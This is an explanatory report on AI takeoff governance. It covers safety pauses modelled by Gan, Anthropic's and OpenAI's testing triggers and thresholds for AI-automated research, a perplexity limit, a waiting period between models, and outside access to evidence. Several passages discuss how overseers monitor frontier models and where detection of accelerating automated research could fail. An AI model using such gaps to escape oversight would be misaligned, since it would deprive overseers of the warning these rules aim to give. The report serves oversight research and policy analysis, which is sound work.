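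| Path | Length of takeoff | Safety work, in months at the usual rate | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 months | 18 | 75% |
| 12-month safety pause from month 1.5, then the usual research share | 24 months | 38 | 20% |
| 12-month safety pause at the start, then the original pace | 30 months | 44 | 15% |
| A common limit on every company's research share | 69 months | 69 | 4% |

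Every row covers the same distance in capability. Allowing progress to catch up after the pause removes six months of safety work and raises risk by about five percentage points, though the two pauses also start at slightly different times.

A company gains much less time by slowing down moderately. Halving its research share from 50% to 25% postpones the end of takeoff only from 18 months to 22.1, because its compute keeps growing. One company's restraint also lowers the risk much less than a shared limit does, because its rivals slow down only partly.

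The benefit depends on safety research being productive. If it produces nothing, steadily slowing development makes catastrophe more likely, because dangerous models are in use for longer. In one of Gan's examples, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute raises the risk by 5.4 points. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the first model is relatively safe and the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. This assumes that a capability gain is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster gains are more dangerous, catching up after the pause could increase the risk, which is the original worry about overhang.

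Early safety work may also not carry over to later models. If half the knowledge becomes obsolete during the takeoff, a pause at the start lowers the risk by 44 points instead of 60. If better models also triple the rate of safety research by the end, the best time to pause is month nine, when researchers learn faster and what they learn has less time to become obsolete.

Gan's approach also partly answers the objection that nobody knows how much work is needed. Nobody knows how productive safety research will be, but overseers can calculate how productive it would have to be. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the monthly danger below about 5% and can accept a delay of a year. Without safety research, the final model would exceed that limit 57-fold, so researchers must halve the danger 5.8 times. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months.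 The takeoff can last 30 months, so the regulator can't keep the danger below the limit if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the limit is achievable if the company spends the first year entirely on safety and serves no customers until the takeoff ends.

Safety work can also increase without any slowdown. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company moves compute from serving customers to safety work and leaves capability research unchanged. Customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received from its services during the takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Every capability still arrives on its original date, so measuring the takeoff in calendar time or training compute would not show the improvement.

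Accumulating chips also make a pause between countries harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leading country and a rival six months behind that both agree to pause. If the rival secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after two years, it needs only 5.7 months, because it has many more chips and the leader's models haven't changed. The leader therefore has less time to detect the cheating and respond. At the monitoring costs Gan assumes, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. Halving those costs extends this to nearly 32 months.

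## How AI companies test for accelerating research

If AI starts to speed up AI research, people inside the AI companies will probably know first, because they use new models before the public does and know how much compute each one took. The leading companies have written policies on when to test their models and which results would count as a dangerous acceleration. Both the testing schedule and the threshold for danger need a unit of measurement, and the companies have tried compute, months and product releases.

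Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023 and had issued nine versions of it by July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic had hoped that voluntary policies would grow into industry standards or laws.

### When a model needs testing

At first Anthropic allowed up to three months between full rounds of tests. One round finished three days late, and in October 2024 the company doubled the limit to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains that the extra days had improved the tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work.

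Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company had to test a model fully in either of two cases:

- The model was at least four times ahead of the last fully tested one in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

The policy therefore used both units. Anthropic counted improvements made after pre-training in months because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

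Anthropic also measured effective compute differently from researchers who multiply FLOP by a software factor. It planned to test each model during pre-training on subjects such as coding and science, and work out how much more compute the older model would have needed to do as well. If Anthropic's algorithms became four times as efficient, the company would have to run the full tests even if it used no more chips.

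The fourfold trigger covered only pre-training, and only the skills that the chosen tests measured. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question. The six-month trigger was meant to cover everything else, but it works well only if six months of fine-tuning always produces about the same amount of progress. If AI systems took over that research, six months could bring several years' worth of progress.

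The original policy also set a sixfold safety margin between current models and a dangerous capability. That margin is 0.78 OOMs, which gives about six months of warning if developers add 1.5 OOMs a year, or about three weeks if they add one every four weeks. Anthropic dropped the specific margin in 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict from its tests how far away a capability was.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties the company's tests to events. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only its own staff will use the agent. OpenAI tests an existing model again when it changes how people can use the model, for example by letting customers fine-tune it, or when a minor update brings an unexpectedly large gain. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous during development,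 the company picks a point before release to test it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

This arrangement adjusts to the pace of releases, since a company that releases twice as many models tests twice as often. It works less well for a model that keeps improving inside the company, because someone has to judge that the improvement is substantial before ordering the tests that would measure it.

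Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the fourfold trigger. Since version 3 took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all public models, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, these include any internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds.

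Since July 2026, a Risk Report may describe Anthropic as it was up to 30 days before publication. If reports come six months apart, the latest one can be seven months out of date just before the next one appears. The 30-day deadline for internal models is stricter, but it starts only once Anthropic decides that the risk is greater, and that decision has no deadline.

The table compares a compute trigger with a fixed six-month interval at three speeds of research. The figures are calculated from the growth rates in the left column.

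| Growth in effective compute | Time until a fourfold gain | Total growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 OOMs a year, roughly the recent rate | 4.8 months | 5.6× |
| 3 OOMs a year | 2.4 months | 32× |
| One OOM every four weeks | 17 days | About 3 million× |

A compute trigger brings tests closer together as research speeds up, whereas tests at a fixed six-month interval compare models that differ more and more. But at the fastest rate, a fourfold trigger would require new tests every 17 days, and Anthropic had expected each full round to take about a month. Its testers could keep up only if the company stopped training while they worked.

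Something like this had already happened with biological risks. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that its staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial to find out, but it explains that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This was one reason Anthropic rewrote the policy. Others were that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards alone.

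### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than the company would like.

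Version 3 replaced both with a single threshold, which included AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the speed at which capabilities improve.

Anthropic revised the wording again in July. Under version 3.4, its models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if both of these conditions hold:

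- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period without significant help from AI. An extended period covers at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for much of the increase, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

A footnote gives an example in which, in a normal year, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that pace, two years' growth would happen in one year, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

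If AI sped up only software progress and training compute still tripled in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient that year for overall progress to double in speed. At the usual rate of threefold a year, that gain would take three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so software progress would have to triple in speed.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the factor of two. In 2024, the best ECI score's growth nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but doubling the later rate would mean about 30 points a year. Anthropic required a comparison with the fastest extended period, which made the threshold harder to cross but also made a return to normal growth less likely to cross it.

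The July revision also settled how to count cases where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems double it again, so progress continues at the old rate. Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold, because there is no reason to expect acceleration if the two effects keep cancelling out. That makes sense for a measure of pace, but the company would by then depend on AI for half of its progress. If chips became plentiful again, the pace could double without any further improvement in the AI systems, and overseers who watched only the overall pace would have no warning of this.

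Noise in capability scores adds a delay in detecting faster progress. On Anthropic's index, the score of Claude Mythos 5 was uncertain by about 4 points in either direction. If every model's score is that uncertain, the gap between progress at 15 points a year and progress at 30 takes four or five months to exceed the error. By then, a company working at double speed has made eight to ten months of ordinary progress. Anthropic can act sooner, on evidence other than the scores, because its wording includes "or expect".

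### OpenAI's threshold and its critics

OpenAI has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an assessment of the 2025 rules, finds this level low enough, since models below it don't raise worries about self-improvement.

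OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research, and either of two signs is enough to meet it. The early sign is an AI agent that works as a research scientist at a superhuman level. The late sign is a model that causes a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024. This speed-up must last for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

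The late sign is much more demanding than Anthropic's doubling. The table extends the example from Anthropic's footnote to both, assuming each tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same capability gain and training compute still triples every year.

| Pace of overall progress | Growth in effective compute per year | Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
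| Normal | 9× | 3× | Normal |
| Twice as fast (Anthropic) | 81× | 27× | 3 times normal |
| Five times as fast (OpenAI) | About 59,000× | About 20,000× | 9 times normal |

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the late sign comes too late, because about three years of progress could accumulate before it appears. That estimate depends on how long "several months" is. At five times the 2024 pace, three years of progress take about seven months. If OpenAI accepted three months, 15 months of progress would accumulate. A company could also work at four times the 2024 pace indefinitely without the late sign ever appearing, though the other sign still might.

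The same post objects that nobody can measure the late sign, because OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement, explained how to compare one generation with another, or said how many months count as several. This seems right. OpenAI's o1 and o3 differed mainly in how much reinforcement learning they had, and it isn't obvious how to tell whether a later pair of models, perhaps trained differently, is the same distance apart. The early sign is no better defined, since "superhuman" could mean better than the average researcher or better than the best one.

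The post also criticizes OpenAI for judging itself. Self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had examined. As a remedy, the post proposes that developers stop when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon, METR's measure, has reached two months. This threshold would be clear and apply directly to a model's abilities, so nobody would need to wait several months to establish a trend. But two working months are about 334 hours, roughly 20 times the longest horizon that METR can reliably measure with its current tasks. Someone would first have to build and time a large set of tasks that take people weeks.

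OpenAI attaches a stronger consequence to its threshold than Anthropic does. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in some cases, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors or when all of them have strong safety measures. However, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, though it must keep them stricter than the rival's and announce the change.

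In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level in any category. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach that level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework at that time. OpenAI therefore had some warning that a model might reach the threshold, but hadn't finished its rules for responding.

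### What the companies have found

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. OpenAI wrote that month that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today," in a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, which was closer to the threshold. This doesn't show that Anthropic crossed it. METR may have used a slow period as its baseline, whereas the policy calls for the fastest, and something other than automation may have caused the speedup. But the estimate's interval extends well above 2, so the possibility that Anthropic crossed the threshold is no longer easy to dismiss.

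OpenAI's models also improved much faster at predicting text in 2026 than before, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI attributes most of this acceleration to long-term investment in research and compute and only part of it to automation, although AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

These causes are difficult to separate because a single result can depend on all of them. A researcher may have the idea, AI agents may run the experiments, and a new data centre may provide the compute. Comparing similar teams with and without AI systems would give the best evidence, but no company wants to keep a team without them for long. Anthropic's standard of "plausible" attribution is a reasonable response, since waiting for proof could take longer than the acceleration itself.

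### Why AI can do much of the work without doubling the pace

The companies have also published figures on how much of the work AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, under human supervision. OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Progress doesn't increase in proportion to the amount of work done, so these figures don't show that AI is close to taking over research.

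As a rough illustration of the difference, suppose the 26% is work that Anthropic's staff would otherwise have done, that it now takes none of their time, and that they spend the time saved on the rest of their work. They would then get through about 35% more work. On Davidson and Houlden's figures, thinking drives half of software progress and software drives half of all progress, so software would improve about 16% faster and overall progress would be about 8% faster.

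The same arithmetic gives much larger effects at higher shares:

| Share of research work done by AI | Human researchers get through | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times as much | 1.16 times as fast | 1.08 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times as much | 1.41 times as fast | 1.21 times as fast |
| 75% | 4 times as much | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 89% | 9 times as much | 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |

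On these assumptions, the company wouldn't reach Anthropic's threshold until AI did almost nine tenths of the work. Raising that share from 75% to 89% more than doubles what each researcher gets done. A steady rise in the share of automated work could therefore speed up research slowly at first and then sharply.

OpenAI's figure needs a different calculation because its agents act as extra workers in parallel. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times the labour of its human staff. With Davidson and Houlden's allowance for duplicated work, this would make software progress about 53% faster and overall progress about 26% faster. The true effect could be smaller if agents spend many of their days on failed attempts or on experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run, or larger if they do things that people can't.

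The figures also leave out what kind of work AI does. Having AI do routine coding saves time, but if the bottleneck is choosing the next experiment, the extra code may only leave more ideas waiting for a decision or for chips. An AI system that improved those choices could speed up research a great deal while doing only a small share of the work.

#### How much more productive researchers must become

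Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, disagree about how large a productivity gain would double the pace of progress. Anthropic's estimate works out to roughly fortyfold, while Redwood estimates that researchers would need to do the same work about five times as fast.

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, which is a tenth of what Anthropic thinks is necessary but most of what Redwood thinks is necessary. Todd's lower estimate of the gain, 1.6 times, is well below both levels.

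The two sides may disagree partly because they mean different things by productivity. Five people working at normal speed get in each other's way and repeat each other's experiments, while one person working five times as fast can use each result to choose the next step. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling researchers' speed makes software progress 41% faster, while doubling their number makes it 23% faster. To triple the pace of software progress, and so double the overall pace, a company would need either 39 times as many researchers or researchers who work 9 times as fast.

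The first number is close to Anthropic's estimate and the second is nearer to Redwood's, so one model can produce both, though neither organisation necessarily used it. To match Redwood's figure exactly, thinking would have to account for about two thirds of software progress instead of half. Both estimates remain possible because historical data don't settle how well thinking can replace experiments. It would help if companies asked their staff separately how much faster they finish a given project and how many more projects they run at once.

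### A shared scale for capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that different companies could use to agree on limits. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text or code that it hasn't seen. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The company tracks its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

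A token is a word or part of a word. Lower log-perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 scores about 0.91. Models that score below 0.8 have shown transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one that scores about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects more such abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70.

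Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to exceed a certain score until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. The limit would have no set end date, so companies would wait as long as the safety research took, whether three months or three years.

A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on training compute. A company that found much better pre-training algorithms would need fewer chips to reach the perplexity limit, but the limit would still apply. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure for setting the pace.

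The main weakness of a perplexity limit, which Anthropic's old fourfold trigger shared, is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make large gains through reinforcement learning. Perplexity also doesn't directly predict success at particular tasks. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next range and may not be testing for them. Companies could use a limit to decide where to stop, but they would need other tests to identify the danger.

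Comparing companies is also difficult because each uses different data. OpenAI's published scores come from its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Companies could train on a shared public test set, by accident or on purpose, which would raise their scores without any gain in ability. An independent organisation could keep a secret test set and run it on every company's models, but it would need access to the models before release.

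OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later built on the idea. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a series of capability thresholds, measured by perplexity and other tests. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

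### A waiting period between models

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule in calendar time. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days between completing a new frontier model and using it to build a more capable successor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*). He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

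If every new model had to help build the next one, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four. The rule acts directly on the feedback loop, and an inspector could check it from the company's usage records without measuring capability. But it doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, so a company could use the wait to gather more chips or collect more ideas from its existing models, and then make a larger improvement.

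Anthropic itself plans to try the idea with a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). OpenAI took about nine days to trace the 2026 Hugging Face attack, which would fit within that wait. In the Medicare case the same year, 83 days passed before OpenAI told the agency concerned, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Two weeks may be long enough to catch an obvious problem in a new model, but probably not one that takes months to notice.

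Amodei also proposes letting the authorities stop a company from training or using a model whose abilities have passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. The two rules partly cover each other's gaps, since the waiting period limits how often a company can take a step and the capability limits restrict how far it can go.

### Who can see the evidence

All these rules depend on figures that the companies hold. Outsiders can run benchmarks on a public model, but they can't see how much of its development was automated or how quickly its successor is improving. The mandatory reports that Chan and colleagues suggest would let a government see a change in the research before it appeared in released models, but the government would still have to trust the companies' numbers or find a way to audit them.

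Amodei proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access. Anthropic already has such an arrangement. Evaluators who can see experiments, usage records and staff discussions could check whether automation caused a faster pace, which is impossible to determine from public benchmarks. They could also learn about a new model during the waiting period instead of after its release.

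OpenAI uses outside evaluators when it decides a release needs deeper testing, if suitable evaluators are available. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and gives most other staff a version with few redactions. Anthropic must get an outside review if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The reviewers receive the private report and have 30 days to publish comments. They may criticise the company but can't disclose confidential details such as a model's size or design.

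Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, which it admits has been difficult to define in practice. The policy guarantees an outside review only after Anthropic has concluded that its models can replace its researchers or that the acceleration has begun or is coming, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, asks for one earlier.
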